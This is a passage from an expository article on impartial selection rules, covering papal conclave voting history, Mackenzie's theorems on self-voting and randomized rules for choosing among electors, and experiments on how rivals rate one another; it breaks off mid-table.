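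Pius XII also added one vote to the quota. He explained that this would remove any doubt about whether the winner's own vote was among the two-thirds, and he cited Gregory's rules of 1621. Mackenzie infers that the extra vote replaced the signatures. This fits the text better than the other explanation he considers, the wartime occupation of Rome. Later popes removed the extra vote twice and restored it once.

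| Pope and year of the rule | Votes needed | Conclaves under the rule |
|---|---|---|
| Pius XII, 1945 | two-thirds plus one | 1958 |
| John XXIII, 1962 | two-thirds | 1963 |
| Paul VI, 1975 | two-thirds plus one | both in 1978 |
| John Paul II, 1996 | two-thirds | 2005, 2013, 2025 |

Mackenzie explains these reversals by a conflict between two authorities. A church council had required two-thirds of the votes in 1179, and Gregory required two-thirds not counting the winner's own vote. As long as nobody could vote for himself, the two rules required the same number of votes. After 1945 they differed by one vote, and each pope had to decide which to follow.

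Pius XII's extra vote ensures that a winner has enough support from others, but it does not remove a cardinal's temptation to vote for himself. In a conclave of 133 with the present quota of 89, a cardinal with 88 votes from others can make himself pope by writing his own name. With the extra vote, the quota would be 90, and a cardinal with 89 votes from others could do the same.

A pope who elected himself in this way would still have the support of two-thirds of his colleagues, so the harm to the church might be small. Mackenzie objects that the rule tempts electors to act against their own judgment. Before voting, each cardinal swears that he is choosing "the one who before God I think should be elected". A cardinal with 88 votes might honestly believe he is that person, or might believe somebody else is and want the office anyway. Nobody can tell which is the case, and Gregory's rule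 did not require anyone to.

### Why no way of counting solves the problem

Mackenzie's first theorem shows that the trouble does not come from the particular quota. In his model each of n electors writes down the name of one elector, and a rule turns the ballots into either a winner or no result, which a conclave announces with black smoke. He leaves outsiders out to keep the statements simple. The theorem uses three properties:

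- Impartiality, as before, means that no elector's ballot can change whether that elector wins.
- Anonymous ballots means that the result depends only on how many votes each person receives, so nobody needs to know who cast which.
- Candidate neutrality means that if every ballot exchanges one name for another, the result changes in the same way.

If there are at least two electors and they may vote for themselves, an impartial rule with anonymous ballots either elects the same person every time or never elects anybody. An impartial rule that is neutral between candidates never elects anybody.

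The proof for anonymous ballots first shows that whether an elector i wins can depend only on i's own vote total. Suppose a single vote moves from j to k, neither of whom is i. Because only the totals matter, one can assume that i cast this vote, so by impartiality moving it cannot change whether i wins. Any two sets of totals that give i the same number of votes differ only by a series of such moves, so i wins under both or neither.

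Suppose next that i has v votes, none from himself. If he votes for himself, his total rises to v + 1, but by impartiality this cannot change whether he wins. This holds for every v from 0 to n − 1, so i either wins with any number of votes or never wins. Two people cannot both win every time, so at most one person can ever win.

The proof for neutral rules does not need anonymous ballots, so signed or weighted votes fail too. Mackenzie first shows that if some group of electors can elect one person by being exactly the people who name him, it can elect anybody that way. Let such a group name one of its own members. He can switch his vote to someone else and, by impartiality, he still wins, now with one supporter fewer. The smaller group can therefore elect anybody as well. Repeating the argument shrinks the group to nothing, so a person whom nobody named would have to win. But when all the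 electors name the same person, everyone else is in that position, and with three or more electors several people would have to win at once. (Mackenzie treats the case of two electors separately.)

### What the ban makes possible

If electors cannot vote for themselves, nobody can raise his own total, so the second step of the proof for anonymous ballots fails. Vote totals can then decide who wins without giving anyone power over his own result.

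Mackenzie's second theorem identifies the rules that this allows when three more properties are required. Monotonicity means that a winner still wins if another elector switches to him. Positive unanimity means that an elector whom all the others name must win. Name independence means that if two electors trade places, as both voters and candidates, the result changes to match.

If there are n electors, where n is at least 3, and they cannot vote for themselves, the rules that satisfy impartiality, monotonicity, positive unanimity and any two of anonymous ballots, candidate neutrality and name independence are exactly the quota rules. A quota rule elects a person who gets at least t votes, where t is more than n/2 and at most n − 1, and elects nobody if no one reaches t.

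In outline, impartiality and anonymous ballots again make each elector's result depend only on his own total, although this is harder to prove when electors cannot name themselves. By monotonicity, each elector who can win does so whenever his total reaches some minimum. Candidate neutrality makes this minimum the same for everybody. It must be more than half of n, because otherwise two people could reach it on the same ballot. Positive unanimity excludes rules under which some or all electors can never win.

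With seven or more electors, dropping any one of these conditions allows other rules, some of which might appeal to a designer. Without neutrality, for example, each person can have a different quota, provided any two quotas add up to more than n. A body of seven could require five votes for a sitting president who is also an elector and four for anybody else, and the ballot would remain secret and impartial.

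Mackenzie recommends that the church restore the 1621 rule, a quota rule with t at two-thirds. Ponsatí and Zápal mistakenly report that he wants to return to the 1945 rule of two-thirds plus one. He wants the church to overturn the 1945 changes, and his first theorem shows that the extra vote cannot make a ballot with self-votes impartial.

He also offers two ways to enforce the ban without signatures. In one, each elector picks at random from a set of identical sealed packs, each holding one card for every elector. He openly discards the card with his own name, then in secret casts the card of his choice and discards the rest. For 133 electors this takes 17,689 cards per ballot, but a committee of five needs only 25.

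The other method keeps today's ballot. If someone receives exactly the quota, everybody else immediately votes yes or no on whether they named him, and he wins only if the yes votes reach the quota. This needs much less paper, but an elector with second thoughts could deny his first vote. For a small committee the cards look better, because they do not depend on anyone's honesty.

### What the ban cannot stop

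Mackenzie admits that impartiality, as he defines it, covers only one ballot. A conclave usually has several, and an elector's vote on one can decide whether there is another. Suppose a cardinal's rival has 88 votes and needs one more. If the cardinal votes for him, the election ends. If he votes for somebody else, there is another ballot, and he may win later. Gregory's ban did not prevent this. An elector might also vote dishonestly to improve his position in the two-candidate runoff that follows a long deadlock.

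A single cardinal can block a rival by withholding his vote only when the rival is exactly one vote short, which is about as rare as a decisive self-vote. A group can block a rival much more often. For example, 45 cardinals who refuse to support the front-runner can hold up a conclave of 133 indefinitely, and in a committee of five with a quota of four, two members who hope to be chosen can do the same.

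A ban on self-voting therefore gives a modest benefit with few drawbacks. It seems most worthwhile in small bodies with a simple-majority quota, where one vote often decides the result and a self-vote can be a large share of the votes needed to win. If the main worry is rivals blocking each other, barring electors from being chosen at all helps more, because people who cannot win have no personal reason to prolong the election.

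### When only electors win

Church law lets the conclave choose someone who is not an elector, but the last pope who was not already a cardinal when elected was Urban VI, in 1378. The cardinals who had elected him claimed that they had acted under duress and chose a rival pope, which split the church. The ballot form that Gregory XV later introduced also discouraged votes for outsiders, because the printed words before the space for the elector's choice ended with "my Lord Cardinal".

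When electors choose one of their own, they have had time to judge the candidates, and the winner starts with the support of people whose cooperation he needs. But able outsiders have no real chance, and every elector is a possible candidate, so the temptations Mackenzie worries about affect the whole body. The practice also gives more power to whoever appoints the electors, because that person is choosing the next candidates too.

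In the Catholic Church, early popes could sometimes pick a successor directly, as Felix IV did around 530 when he named Boniface II. Modern popes influence the choice by appointing the cardinals who elect the next pope. Of the 133 cardinals who voted in 2025, Pope Francis had appointed 108, or 81%. Winning took 89 votes, so his appointees could have elected a pope on their own. The other 25 could not have blocked the election, which would have taken 45 votes.

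A pope can also change the electorate by removing electors. In 1970 Paul VI took the vote away from cardinals aged 80 and over. Mackenzie cites the historian Eamon Duffy's suggestion that Paul did this to reduce the influence of Pius XII's appointees.

It is less clear how far appointments determine the result. *When cardinals strategize* (2025) simulates individual cardinals on a computer and estimates the share of conservatives in past conclaves based on which popes had appointed the electors. With that assumption, the model reproduces much of the variation in how long conclaves lasted between 1939 and 2025. But this is weak evidence that popes can choose their successors' views, because the length of an election does not show who benefited from it. The 2013 election is also a reason for doubt, because John Paul II and Benedict XVI had appointed every elector, and the electors chose Francis,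 whose priorities were rather different from either's.

Even so, a designer should not rely on appointees being independent. If E electors each serve S years and vacancies arise at an even rate, a president who fills every vacancy for T years appoints about E × T / S electors. To keep this below the quota q, T must be less than q × S / E. If the society of 20 had five permanent electors with ten-year terms and a quota of three, a vacancy would arise every two years, so a president could appoint two electors in four years and would reach the quota after six. Popes serve for life, so the rules don't stop them from appointing enough electors to reach the quota.

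The designer can shorten the president's term, lengthen the electors' terms, or have someone else appoint the electors. Drawing electors by lot, as the IETF does, most completely prevents office-holders from choosing their own electors, provided they do not control who enters the pool.

### Organisers who are also contenders

The person who calls the electors together and runs their meetings may want the office. The dean of the College of Cardinals organises the conclave. Winfield (2026), in *Pope Leo lays groundwork for future conclave*, describes the dean's part in a change of pope. The dean celebrates the late pope's funeral and helps run the private meetings where the cardinals discuss what the church needs. If he is under 80, he also helps run the election and asks the winner whether he accepts.

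In October 2026 Luis Antonio Tagle, a Filipino cardinal whom many people had expected to become pope in 2025, became dean. His peers elected him and Pope Leo XIV approved the result, according to The Straits Times' *Tagle becomes first Asian dean of Catholic cardinals* (2026). Winfield writes that Leo appointed him, and that this raised his profile as a contender. The dean has to come from the cardinal-bishops, the highest rank of cardinals, which had twelve members at the time. Popes decide who belongs to that rank, so they influence the choice of organiser as well as the choice of electors.

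Catholic World Report's *Cardinal Tagle elected new dean of the College of Cardinals* (2026) notes that a dean has no authority over the other cardinals. Deans served for life until 2019, when Francis introduced five-year terms, and they can now serve at most two. Tagle is 69, so if he serves both terms he will be 79 at the end, and he could vote and be elected pope at any conclave before then.

An organiser can gain simply by being visible. Before the vote, all the other cardinals see the dean at work, including those who have travelled from distant countries and know few of their colleagues. He may also influence which subjects get attention and when discussion ends. The evidence from recent conclaves is mixed. Joseph Ratzinger was dean in 2005 and became Benedict XVI. In 2025 the dean, Giovanni Battista Re, was too old to enter the conclave, so Pietro Parolin presided over the voting,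 and he was not elected despite being a favourite.

The IETF is stricter about this. The president of the Internet Society appoints the Nominating Committee's chair, who must meet the same conditions as a volunteer and so cannot be a sitting office-holder. The chair does not vote on candidates but, like the electors, cannot be chosen. The previous year's chair monitors the work and can start proceedings to remove the new chair.

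The conclave could get a similar result by requiring the dean to be a cardinal over 80. Such a dean would know the electors well and could not vote. Church law would still allow the electors to choose him as pope, but they have not chosen anyone of that age in modern times. In a smaller body, the simplest rule is that whoever runs the election cannot be elected.

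## Choosing one of the electors without rewarding dishonest votes

Mackenzie's quota rules are impartial but can fail to produce a winner, and barring electors from the office excludes good candidates. A faculty that has to choose a dean from among its own members by Friday may want to avoid both problems, so it needs a rule that always picks a winner without giving anyone a reason to vote dishonestly.

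Bodies that choose one of their own electors have good reason to worry about honesty. Robert Lewandowski won FIFA's award for the best men's football player of 2021 with 48 votes, ahead of Lionel Messi with 44. Both could vote because they were captains of their national teams. Cembrano, Fischer and colleagues (2022) point out in *Impartial Selection with Additive Guarantees via Iterated Deletion* that Lewandowski voted for Messi, but Messi did not vote for Lewandowski. Messi may have preferred other players, and we can't tell from the ballots whether he did.

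### Scoring a rule

Researchers represent the votes as a nomination graph, in which each elector is a point and each nomination is an arrow from one elector to another. Electors cannot nominate themselves. In some versions of the problem they may nominate any number of colleagues, including none, and in others each must nominate exactly one.

Suppose five electors each nominate one colleague:

| Elector | a | b | c | d | e |
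|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nominates | b | a | a | a | b |
| Votes received | 3 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The front-runner, the person with the most votes, is a. A rule that elects b scores two-thirds, since b has two-thirds as many votes as a, and a rule that elects c scores zero, since c has no votes. If a rule uses chance, its score is the winner's average number of votes divided by the front-runner's. A rule guarantees one half if its score is at least one half whatever the ballots contain.

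Plurality elects the person with the most votes, so it guarantees 100% of the highest vote count, but it is not impartial. The question is how much of that 100% a designer has to give up for impartiality.

### Rules without chance

If electors may abstain, an impartial rule that always names a winner and uses no chance cannot guarantee the winner any share of the highest vote count. Alon, Fischer and colleagues (2009) prove this in *Sum of Us* with two people. Suppose a and b vote for each other and everybody else abstains. At least one of them must lose, say b. If b withdraws the vote for a, impartiality means that b still loses. But b is then the only person who has received a vote, so the winner has none.

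Alon and colleagues prove that filling several seats at once does not help if the rule must choose exactly k of n electors, even when only one person misses out. Some elector, z, misses out when everyone abstains. There are 2ⁿ⁻¹ cases in which z abstains and each of the other n − 1 electors either nominates z or abstains. A rule with any guarantee has to choose z in all of them except the one without votes, which is an odd number. It chooses every other elector in an even number of cases, because the cases form pairs that differ only in that elector's own ballot, and impartiality means that this ballot cannot affect whether the elector is chosen. The total number of seats filled is therefore odd. But the total is also k × 2ⁿ⁻¹, which is even, so no impartial rule with a guarantee exists.

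These proofs depend on abstentions, so a designer might require everyone to nominate exactly one colleague. Holzman and Moulin proved that, even then, any impartial rule that doesn't use chance will in some situation elect a person whom nobody nominated or reject a person whom everybody else nominated.

The conflict is easy to show with three electors. Suppose a names b, b names c and c names a, so each has one vote. If a wins, let a switch to naming c. Now a and b both name c, so c should win, but impartiality requires that a still wins. The same argument works if b or c wins the original ballot.

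The theorem limits the guarantee to 1/(n − 1). A rule that always elects whomever one fixed elector names reaches this limit, because its winner has at least one vote and nobody can have more than n − 1. In the society of 20, a person with one vote could beat a person with 19. Holzman and Moulin's rule of majority with default does better in many cases. It elects anyone with a majority of the votes, and otherwise elects a default member whom the body has named beforehand and whose ballot does not count. A unanimous favourite always wins, but the default member can win with no votes.

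Both rules treat one elector's ballot differently from the rest, so the ballots cannot be fully secret. Holzman and Moulin proved that this is unavoidable. If an impartial rule doesn't use chance, depends only on the vote totals and always names a winner, it names the same person every time.

If each elector's probability of winning depends only on that elector's own total, as in Mackenzie's theorems, then a rule without randomness must ignore the votes. When one vote moves from elector b to elector a, nobody else's total changes, so nobody else's probability of winning changes either. Exactly one person must win before and after the move, so whatever it adds to a's probability it takes from b's. This is true of any two electors at any totals, so an extra vote must always change a person's probability by the same amount. Without randomness, that probability is always 0 or 1, so it cannot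 change by the same nonzero amount with both the first vote and the second. The amount must therefore be zero.

### Drawing one ballot

By the same argument, if the rule for a secret ballot may use chance, each extra vote must add the same amount to a person's probability of winning. If a person without votes must never win, each of the n votes must add exactly 1/n, because the probabilities sum to 1. The only such rule is to draw one ballot at random and elect the person named on it. Olckers and Walsh report that Mackenzie published this theorem in 2015. Gibbard's earlier theorem on voting with chance leads to the same rule from quite different requirements.

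In the example, a wins 60% of the time and b 40%, so the winner has 2.6 votes on average, or 87% of the front-runner's three. Across all possible ballots, the rule does worst when the front-runner is only moderately popular and the other votes are scattered. With 100 electors, if one person has ten votes and 90 others have one each, the winner has 1.9 votes on average, or 19% of the front-runner's ten. In general, with n electors, the share of the front-runner's votes that the rule guarantees on average falls roughly as 2/√n.

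For very small bodies the rule is hard to beat. If five electors nominate one colleague each, the score never falls below 70%.

### Letting half the electors judge the other half

An impartial rule can also count ballots only from electors who can no longer win. Alon and colleagues toss a coin for each elector to make them a judge or a contender. Only the judges' ballots count, and the contender with the most votes wins, with ties broken at random. If every elector becomes a judge, the rule picks one of them at random. A judge can win only in that case, when no ballot affects the result.

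This rule guarantees that the winner averages at least a quarter of the front-runner's votes. The front-runner is a contender half the time, and on average half of the front-runner's supporters are then judges. If only one person votes in a large body, the winner's average share is barely above a quarter.

In the example, the coins can fall in 32 ways. If a is a contender and b a judge, a always wins, and if the roles are reversed, b always wins. If both are judges, the office usually goes to someone nobody nominated. Across all 32 cases, a wins 41.9% of the time, b wins 32.5%, and c, d or e wins 25.6%.

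### Examining electors in a random order

Even an impartial rule that uses chance cannot guarantee more than one half if people may abstain. Suppose again that a and b nominate each other and nobody else votes. At least one of them, say b, wins with probability at most one half. If b withdraws the nomination of a, b becomes the only person with a vote, but b's probability of winning stays the same because the rule is impartial.

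*Optimal Impartial Selection* (Fischer and Klimm, 2013) gives a rule that reaches this limit. It examines the electors one by one in a random order, starting with the first as provisional winner. For each newcomer, it counts the votes they received from everyone earlier in the order except the provisional winner. If the newcomer has at least as many votes as the provisional winner had on taking the lead, the newcomer takes over. The old provisional winner can no longer win, so their ballot now counts too.

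In the example, suppose the order is c, a, e, d, b.

- c starts as provisional winner with no votes.
- a comes next. Only c has named a, and c's ballot does not count yet, but zero votes are enough to match c. Now a takes over, c's ballot counts, and a has one vote.
- e and d have no votes and drop out.
- b has votes from a and e. The ballot of a does not count yet, but the one from e is enough to match a's single vote. So b takes over and wins with two votes.

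Here a loses because two supporters, b and d, came later in the order. If the order were c, d, e, a, b, then a would have two votes when examined and b could not catch up.

Over all 120 orders, a wins 74 times and b wins 46 times.

| Rule | a wins (3 votes) | b wins (2 votes) | c, d or e wins (no votes) | Winner's average votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judges and contenders | 41.9% | 32.5% | 25.6% | 1.91 |
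| One ballot at random | 60.0% | 40.0% | 0% | 2.60 |
| Random order | 61.7% | 38.3% | 0% | 2.62 |

Bousquet, Norin and Vetta (2014), in *A Near-Optimal Mechanism for Impartial Selection*, give a short proof that the random-order rule picks a winner with, on average, at least half as many votes as the front-runner. Suppose the front-runner has m supporters, j of whom come before the front-runner in the order. If the front-runner takes the lead, all j of those supporters' votes count. If not, the provisional winner must already have at least j counted votes. The provisional winner's count never falls, so in both cases the final winner has at least j votes. Since the order is random, j is equally likely to be any number from 0 to m, and its average is m/2.

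The guarantee of one half comes from the worst case, when only one person votes. Fischer and Klimm show that if nobody abstains, the rule guarantees at least 7/12, or 58%. The guarantee also improves when the front-runner has many votes. Suppose the strongest rival's counted votes equal a share s of the front-runner's total. The front-runner wins if more than that share of their supporters come before them in the order, which has a probability of about 1 − s. Otherwise the winner has at least a share s of the front-runner's total. The average is therefore at least 1 − s + s², which has a minimum of three-quarters at s = ½.

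The drawback is that the rule counts ballots one at a time, so somebody has to know who cast each one. Fischer and Klimm note that a rule with a few large groups gives partial secrecy, since the officials can count each group's ballots together. They show that examining k groups in turn in the same way guarantees (k − 1)/2k, which is the earlier quarter for two groups and 45% for ten. A body that worries about retaliation might reasonably accept 45%, or draw one ballot instead.

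### One nomination each

Most small bodies give each elector exactly one vote, and Cembrano, Fischer and Klimm (2023), in *Improved Bounds for Single-Nomination Impartial Selection*, give the best results for this case. They prove that the random-order rule guarantees exactly two-thirds. More precisely, if the front-runner has m votes and m is even, the guarantee is

(3m + 2)/(4m + 4),

and an odd m above one gives the same figure as m − 1. With two or three votes the guarantee is two-thirds, with ten it is 73%, and it approaches three-quarters as m grows.

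The random-order rule is not quite the best possible. Cembrano and colleagues mix it with another rule and reach 2105/3147, or 66.9%, a gain of about a fifth of a percentage point. They also prove that no impartial rule can guarantee more than

(3n³ − 19n² + 30n − 4) / (4n(n − 2)(n − 4))

with n electors, where n is at least six. This limit is lowest with seven electors, at 76/105, or 72.4%. With 20 electors it is 73.8%, and it approaches three-quarters as n grows. The best guarantee that works for bodies of every size therefore lies between 66.9% and 72.4%. No paper seems to have closed this gap in 2026. The difference is too small to matter much to a designer, who would do better to spend the effort on deciding whether the ballots can be signed.

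### When the front-runner has many votes

The random-order rule cannot do better than three-quarters, because about half of the front-runner's supporters may come too late for their ballots to count. Bousquet and colleagues solve this by making the order less random. Their rule first picks a small random sample of electors, who can no longer win, and uses their ballots to estimate how many votes everybody else has. It then sorts the others into groups by estimated votes and examines the groups from lowest to highest. As in the random-order rule, a ballot counts only once its author can no longer win. Strong candidates are therefore examined late, when most of their supporters' ballots already count.

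In the example, suppose the sample consists only of c, who named a. Then a looks strongest, so the rule examines b, d and e first, and a almost certainly wins.

If the sample includes each elector with probability ε, the rule guarantees at least 1 − 8ε, provided the front-runner has enough votes. The proof requires about 2304/ε⁸ votes, whatever the size of the electorate. To guarantee more than three-quarters, ε must be below 1/32, so the front-runner would need more than 2.5 quadrillion votes. Bousquet and colleagues did not try to make this number small, and the rule probably works well with far fewer votes, but the proof gives no guarantee for a body of 20 or even 133.

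### Allowing no winner

All of these limits assume that the rule must name exactly one person. If it may name nobody, impartiality is much easier to achieve, as Mackenzie's quota rules show. But even a simple-majority quota can leave the office empty when someone has half the votes.

*Impartial Selection with Additive Approximation Guarantees* (2019) compares such rules by votes lost, meaning the front-runner's votes minus the winner's. If nobody wins, all of the front-runner's votes are lost. The worst shares occur when the front-runner has only one or two votes, so few votes are lost in those cases. The majority rule can lose up to n/2 votes.

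Cembrano and colleagues lower this with a rule they call iterated deletion, which uses two thresholds, t and a higher one, T. The rule repeatedly finds the elector with the most votes among those whose ballots still stand, deletes the ballot that elector cast, and updates the totals. It stops when none of the electors whose ballots still stand has at least t votes. The person with the most remaining votes then wins if they have at least T, and otherwise nobody wins.

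For five electors, suitable thresholds are t = 2 and T = 3. In the example, the rule first deletes a's nomination of b, which leaves b with one vote. Nobody else has two, so the deletions stop, and a wins with three votes.

If b had named c instead of a, then a would have only two votes and nobody would win. So b cannot win by lying, but can stop a from winning. If the body then votes again, b gets another chance, which is the same weakness Mackenzie found in the conclave.

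If each elector makes one nomination, suitable thresholds limit the loss to √(8n) votes. For 133 electors this is 32 votes, compared with 66 under the majority rule, so somebody always wins if the front-runner has at least 33. For 20 electors the limit is 12, which is worse than the majority rule's ten. Setting t a little above a third of the electorate and T = t + 1 lowers the limit there to eight.

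The method uses no randomness and works best in large electorates. With 10,000 electors, the winner is never more than 282 votes behind the front-runner. If the front-runner has 4,000 votes, the winner therefore has at least 3,718, or about 93% as many.

All of this depends on limiting how many people each elector may nominate. Cembrano and colleagues prove that if electors may name as many colleagues as they like, every impartial rule that doesn't use chance will sometimes elect nobody, or someone with no votes, even when one person has a vote from everybody else. A body that wants approval voting, as Venice did, therefore needs to use chance or bar its electors from being chosen.

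### Allowing two winners

Some offices can go to two people, for example as co-chairs. Olckers and Walsh describe a rule for this from Tamura and Ohseto, called plurality with runners-up. Everyone with the most votes wins. If only one person has the most votes, a runner-up who is one vote behind and nominated the front-runner also wins.

In the example, b is one vote behind a and has named a, so both win. If b names c instead, a and b tie with two votes each and both still win, so b loses nothing by naming the front-runner. The rule satisfies both of Holzman and Moulin's conditions when there are at least four electors. Ballots can be secret because whether b wins depends only on the totals without b's vote.

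Under this rule, every winner has at most one vote fewer than the front-runner. *Optimal Impartial Correspondences* (2023) proves that no impartial rule of this kind can guarantee that every winner has the most votes. The number of winners is harder to control. If five electors nominate one another in a circle, all five win, and any one of them can cut that to two by naming a different person. Tamura and Ohseto have a version with at most two winners, but it breaks ties by a fixed order, which favors people early in the order.

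Drawing lots between the winners to fill a single office would not always be impartial, because an elector who reduces the number of winners raises their own chance in the draw. Choosing a larger group is easier. *Deterministic Impartial Selection with Weights* (Cembrano, Griesbach and Stahlberg, 2023) covers elections in which electors give one another scores instead of single votes. If at most k of n electors may be chosen, and k is at least 2√n, its method guarantees a group with at least roughly k/(2n) of the highest possible total score, without using chance. When 20 electors choose up to ten of themselves, that is about a quarter. The best earlier guarantee was 1/k, or a tenth, and covered only unscored votes.

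### Using outside information

A designer often has some idea of who will be popular. *Impartial Selection with Predictions* (Cembrano, Fischer and Klimm, 2025) studies rules that start with a prediction of the front-runner, for example from an outside expert or a computer model. When each person makes one nomination, the paper uses the random-order rule but always examines the predicted person last, when everybody else's ballot can count. If the prediction is right, the winner always has as many votes as the front-runner. If it is wrong, the rule still guarantees one half.

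In the example, *a* wins every time if the prediction is correct. If the prediction is *b*, *a* still wins a third of the time, and the winner averages 2.33 votes, or 78% of the front-runner's total.

A more cautious designer can use this rule with probability ρ and the ordinary random-order rule otherwise. This guarantees 2/3 + ρ/3 when the prediction is right and 2/3 − ρ/6 when it is wrong. The two guarantees can never add up to more than 3/2, and the rule that always uses the prediction reaches this limit. If electors may name any number of colleagues, the limit falls to 1.

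The prediction has to come from outside the body. If it came from a practice vote among the same electors, they could improve their own chances by leaving rivals off their practice ballots, and the procedure would no longer be impartial.

Caragiannis, Christodoulou and Protopapas (2021), in *Impartial selection with prior information*, use such knowledge to choose a default winner. The person with the most votes wins, and the default winner takes office if there is a tie for first place. If electors vote independently and the designer knows how likely each person is to get a vote, the average number of votes lost grows no faster than (ln n)². Even ignoring the ballots and appointing the person with the highest expected total loses only on the order of √(n ln n) votes on average. But electors who talk to one another do not vote independently, and Caragiannis and colleagues note that little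 is possible when votes are correlated.

### Should some electors only judge?

The IETF addresses this problem with a separate jury whose members cannot win. *Optimal Allocation with Peer Information* (Niemeyer and Preusser, 2025) examines when a jury is the best a designer can do. In its model, the designer wants the office to go to the best person, and each member of the group may know something about the others. A jury is always optimal only in groups of up to three members if the designer must fill the office, or two if it can stay empty.

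In larger groups, a jury wastes information. Impartiality means that if a rule elects someone on a given set of ballots, it must still elect them if only their own ballot changes. The rule can therefore elect a member or use that member's opinion, but not both. A jury fixes whose opinions count and who can be elected before anyone votes. A better rule decides this from the ballots, using the opinions of members who turn out to be well informed and electing from those who turn out to be strong. Randomness helps because a member can win with some probability while their ballot affects how the remaining probability is shared among the others.

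The best possible rules are too complicated to use. Niemeyer and Preusser prove that finding the best rule that doesn't use chance is NP-hard, and suggest a simpler rule. It ranks members by what the others report about them and picks one at random from the top places. That person takes office only if they would have been in those places whatever they had put on their own ballot. Otherwise the office stays empty. This works nearly as well as the best rule when no single member's opinion matters much to the ranking of many others, which is more plausible in a large society than in a committee of five.

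A jury is still easier to explain, and its members can vote in secret.

### Friends, pacts and spite

All of these guarantees assume that electors care about winning themselves and otherwise vote for whoever deserves the office. Fischer and Klimm note that electors may also care who else wins, as long as their own chances come first. An elector with a friend in the running then has no selfish reason to lie, but may still name the friend. If one of five ballots is drawn at random to decide the result, that vote raises the friend's chance of winning by 20 percentage points. Drawing a ballot is still strategy-proof, since electors always do best by naming the colleague they most want to win, but that may not be the colleague they think would do the job best.

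If the designer knows which electors are close to one another, dividing the electors into judges and contenders can help, because friends can be put in the same group, where their votes for one another do not count. Olckers and Walsh describe this for academic peer review, where reviewers declare conflicts of interest. The method does not address undeclared friendships.

Spite can distort votes in a similar way. In the example, if b names c instead of a, a's chance of winning when one ballot is drawn falls from 60% to 40%. b's chance stays at 40%, so the two are now level. Under any impartial rule, an elector who dislikes a rival can vote this way without affecting their own chance of winning.

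Pacts are the hardest problem, and electors can gain from them even under an impartial rule. Suppose the body picks the winner by drawing one ballot at random, and c and d agree to nominate each other instead of a. Each of them goes from no chance of winning to 20%, while a's chance falls from 60% to 20%.

Alon and colleagues prove that no rule can prevent such pacts and also perform well. For a single office, suppose everyone abstains. At least two electors must then have a probability of winning of 1/(n − 1) or less, because otherwise the probabilities would add up to more than 1. Now suppose these two nominate each other. If the rule prevents pacts, at least one of them does not gain, so that person's probability is still at most 1/(n − 1). If that person then withdraws the nomination they made, their probability stays the same by impartiality, and they are now the only person with a vote.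 The guarantee is therefore at most 1/(n − 1). In the society of 20 this is 5.3%, barely better than the 5% from choosing a member at random.

The proof counts a pact as successful only if every member gains, so it does not cover pacts that depend on payments or promises. *Change the Funnel, Not Who May Submit* (2026) cites Naghizadeh and Liu's analysis of a US National Science Foundation trial in which grant applicants reviewed one another. They argued that even two applicants working together could do significant harm. The trial did not use an impartial rule, but such a rule would not have stopped two applicants from trading good reviews.

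A designer can make pacts less useful, without ruling them out, by randomly dividing the electors into judges and contenders. A trade of votes between two people then matters only if one becomes a judge and the other a contender, and it helps only the contender. Neither knows in advance whether the trade will count or which of them it will help.

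## How people vote when they are in the running

An impartial rule gives up some accuracy to remove a reason to lie, so it is worth having only if electors would otherwise lie. Experiments and office records suggest that people who compete with one another mark down their rivals, though most lie much less than they could.

### Counting a rival's envelopes

Carpenter, Matthews and Schirm (2007), in *Tournaments and Office Politics*, paid 160 students to prepare letters for posting. In each of 20 sessions, eight students spent 30 minutes printing letters and addressing envelopes by hand. Each student then counted the envelopes of the other seven and rated the quality of one from each person's pile from 0 to 1. A letter carrier with no stake in the result also counted and rated all the envelopes.

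Some students earned a dollar per envelope, adjusted for quality. Others also competed for a $25 bonus for the most productive worker in the session. In one version of the contest only an experimenter's assessment counted, and in the other the colleagues' assessments counted too.

| Pay | Output per student, by the letter carrier's assessment | By the colleagues' assessments | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
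| No bonus | 11.1 | 11.7 | +0.6 |
| Bonus, colleagues have no say | 12.3 | 11.3 | −1.0 |
| Bonus, colleagues have a say | 9.6 | 7.6 | −2.0 |

When colleagues helped to decide the bonus, they credited one another with 21% less work than the letter carrier did. A shortfall about half as large appeared even when their assessments could not affect anybody's pay. The evidence for this smaller shortfall is weak (p = 0.09), but if it is real, an impartial rule would not remove all of the underrating, because it does nothing about rivalry itself.

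A student who cared only about the bonus would have reported zero envelopes for everyone else, but this happened in only nine of about 280 assessments. Most students preferred lies that were harder to prove. They marked down the quality of a colleague's work by about 0.19 on the 0-to-1 scale when the colleague had produced as much as they had, but they systematically undercounted envelopes only for colleagues who had produced more.

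Students in this version produced less than those in either of the other groups, and only 60% of them expected others to count their work correctly. Those who expected a correct count undercounted others' work less. Perhaps trust makes people more honest, or dishonest people expect others to be dishonest. The published version, Carpenter, Matthews and Schirm (2010), reports the same pattern. Olckers and Walsh list it with 224 participants.

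### What makes rivalry worse

In *Peer review and competition in the art exhibition game* (Balietti, Goldstone and Helbing, 2016), 144 students created artworks and scored one another's. When the winners had to share a prize, participants scored direct competitors lower than others. When every winner received the same prize, however many there were, they scored both groups about equally. Competition also led to more varied art and less agreement among reviewers.

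A single office is like an extreme case of the shared prize, because only one person can win it. In the laboratory contests of *Sabotage in Tournaments* (2011), participants harmed one another more when the gap between the winner's and the losers' pay was larger, and less when the experimenters openly called the harmful option "sabotage". A body could therefore reduce the privileges of its office, or print a plain description of a dishonest vote on the ballot. The description would cost almost nothing to print, and the conclave's oath already does something similar.

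Rules about who may win can also change whom people compete against. Olckers and Walsh describe an experiment in which 200 students worked in groups of two men and two women and reported on one another's output, with higher pay for the top two. When one of the two winners had to be a woman, women under-reported other women's work more often. Men sabotaged women and men equally. So if an office rotates between factions, as Genoa's dogeship once did, members of the faction whose turn it is should expect the most trouble from one another.

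### Praise for people who are no threat

Laboratory experiments offer small prizes, and their participants are mostly strangers. In *Discovery of Bias and Strategic Behavior in Crowdsourced Performance Assessment*, Huang, Shum and colleagues (2019) studied people with careers at stake, using 7,778 ratings that 153 employees of a Chinese professional service firm gave one another between 2010 and 2014. Everyone in a department rated everyone else from 0 to 10. To qualify for promotion, an employee had to be rated in the top half of their rank within the department and meet objective requirements such as tenure and project experience.

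Those objective requirements let Huang and colleagues compare how people rated rivals, meaning coworkers of the same rank, with how they rated everyone else. The table's estimates are relative to the rating that someone of a different rank gave an employee who had not met the requirements.

| Employee being rated | Rated by someone of a different rank | Rated by someone of the same rank |
|---|---|---|
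| Has not met the requirements | 0 | +0.44 |
| Has met the requirements | +0.17 | +0.11 |

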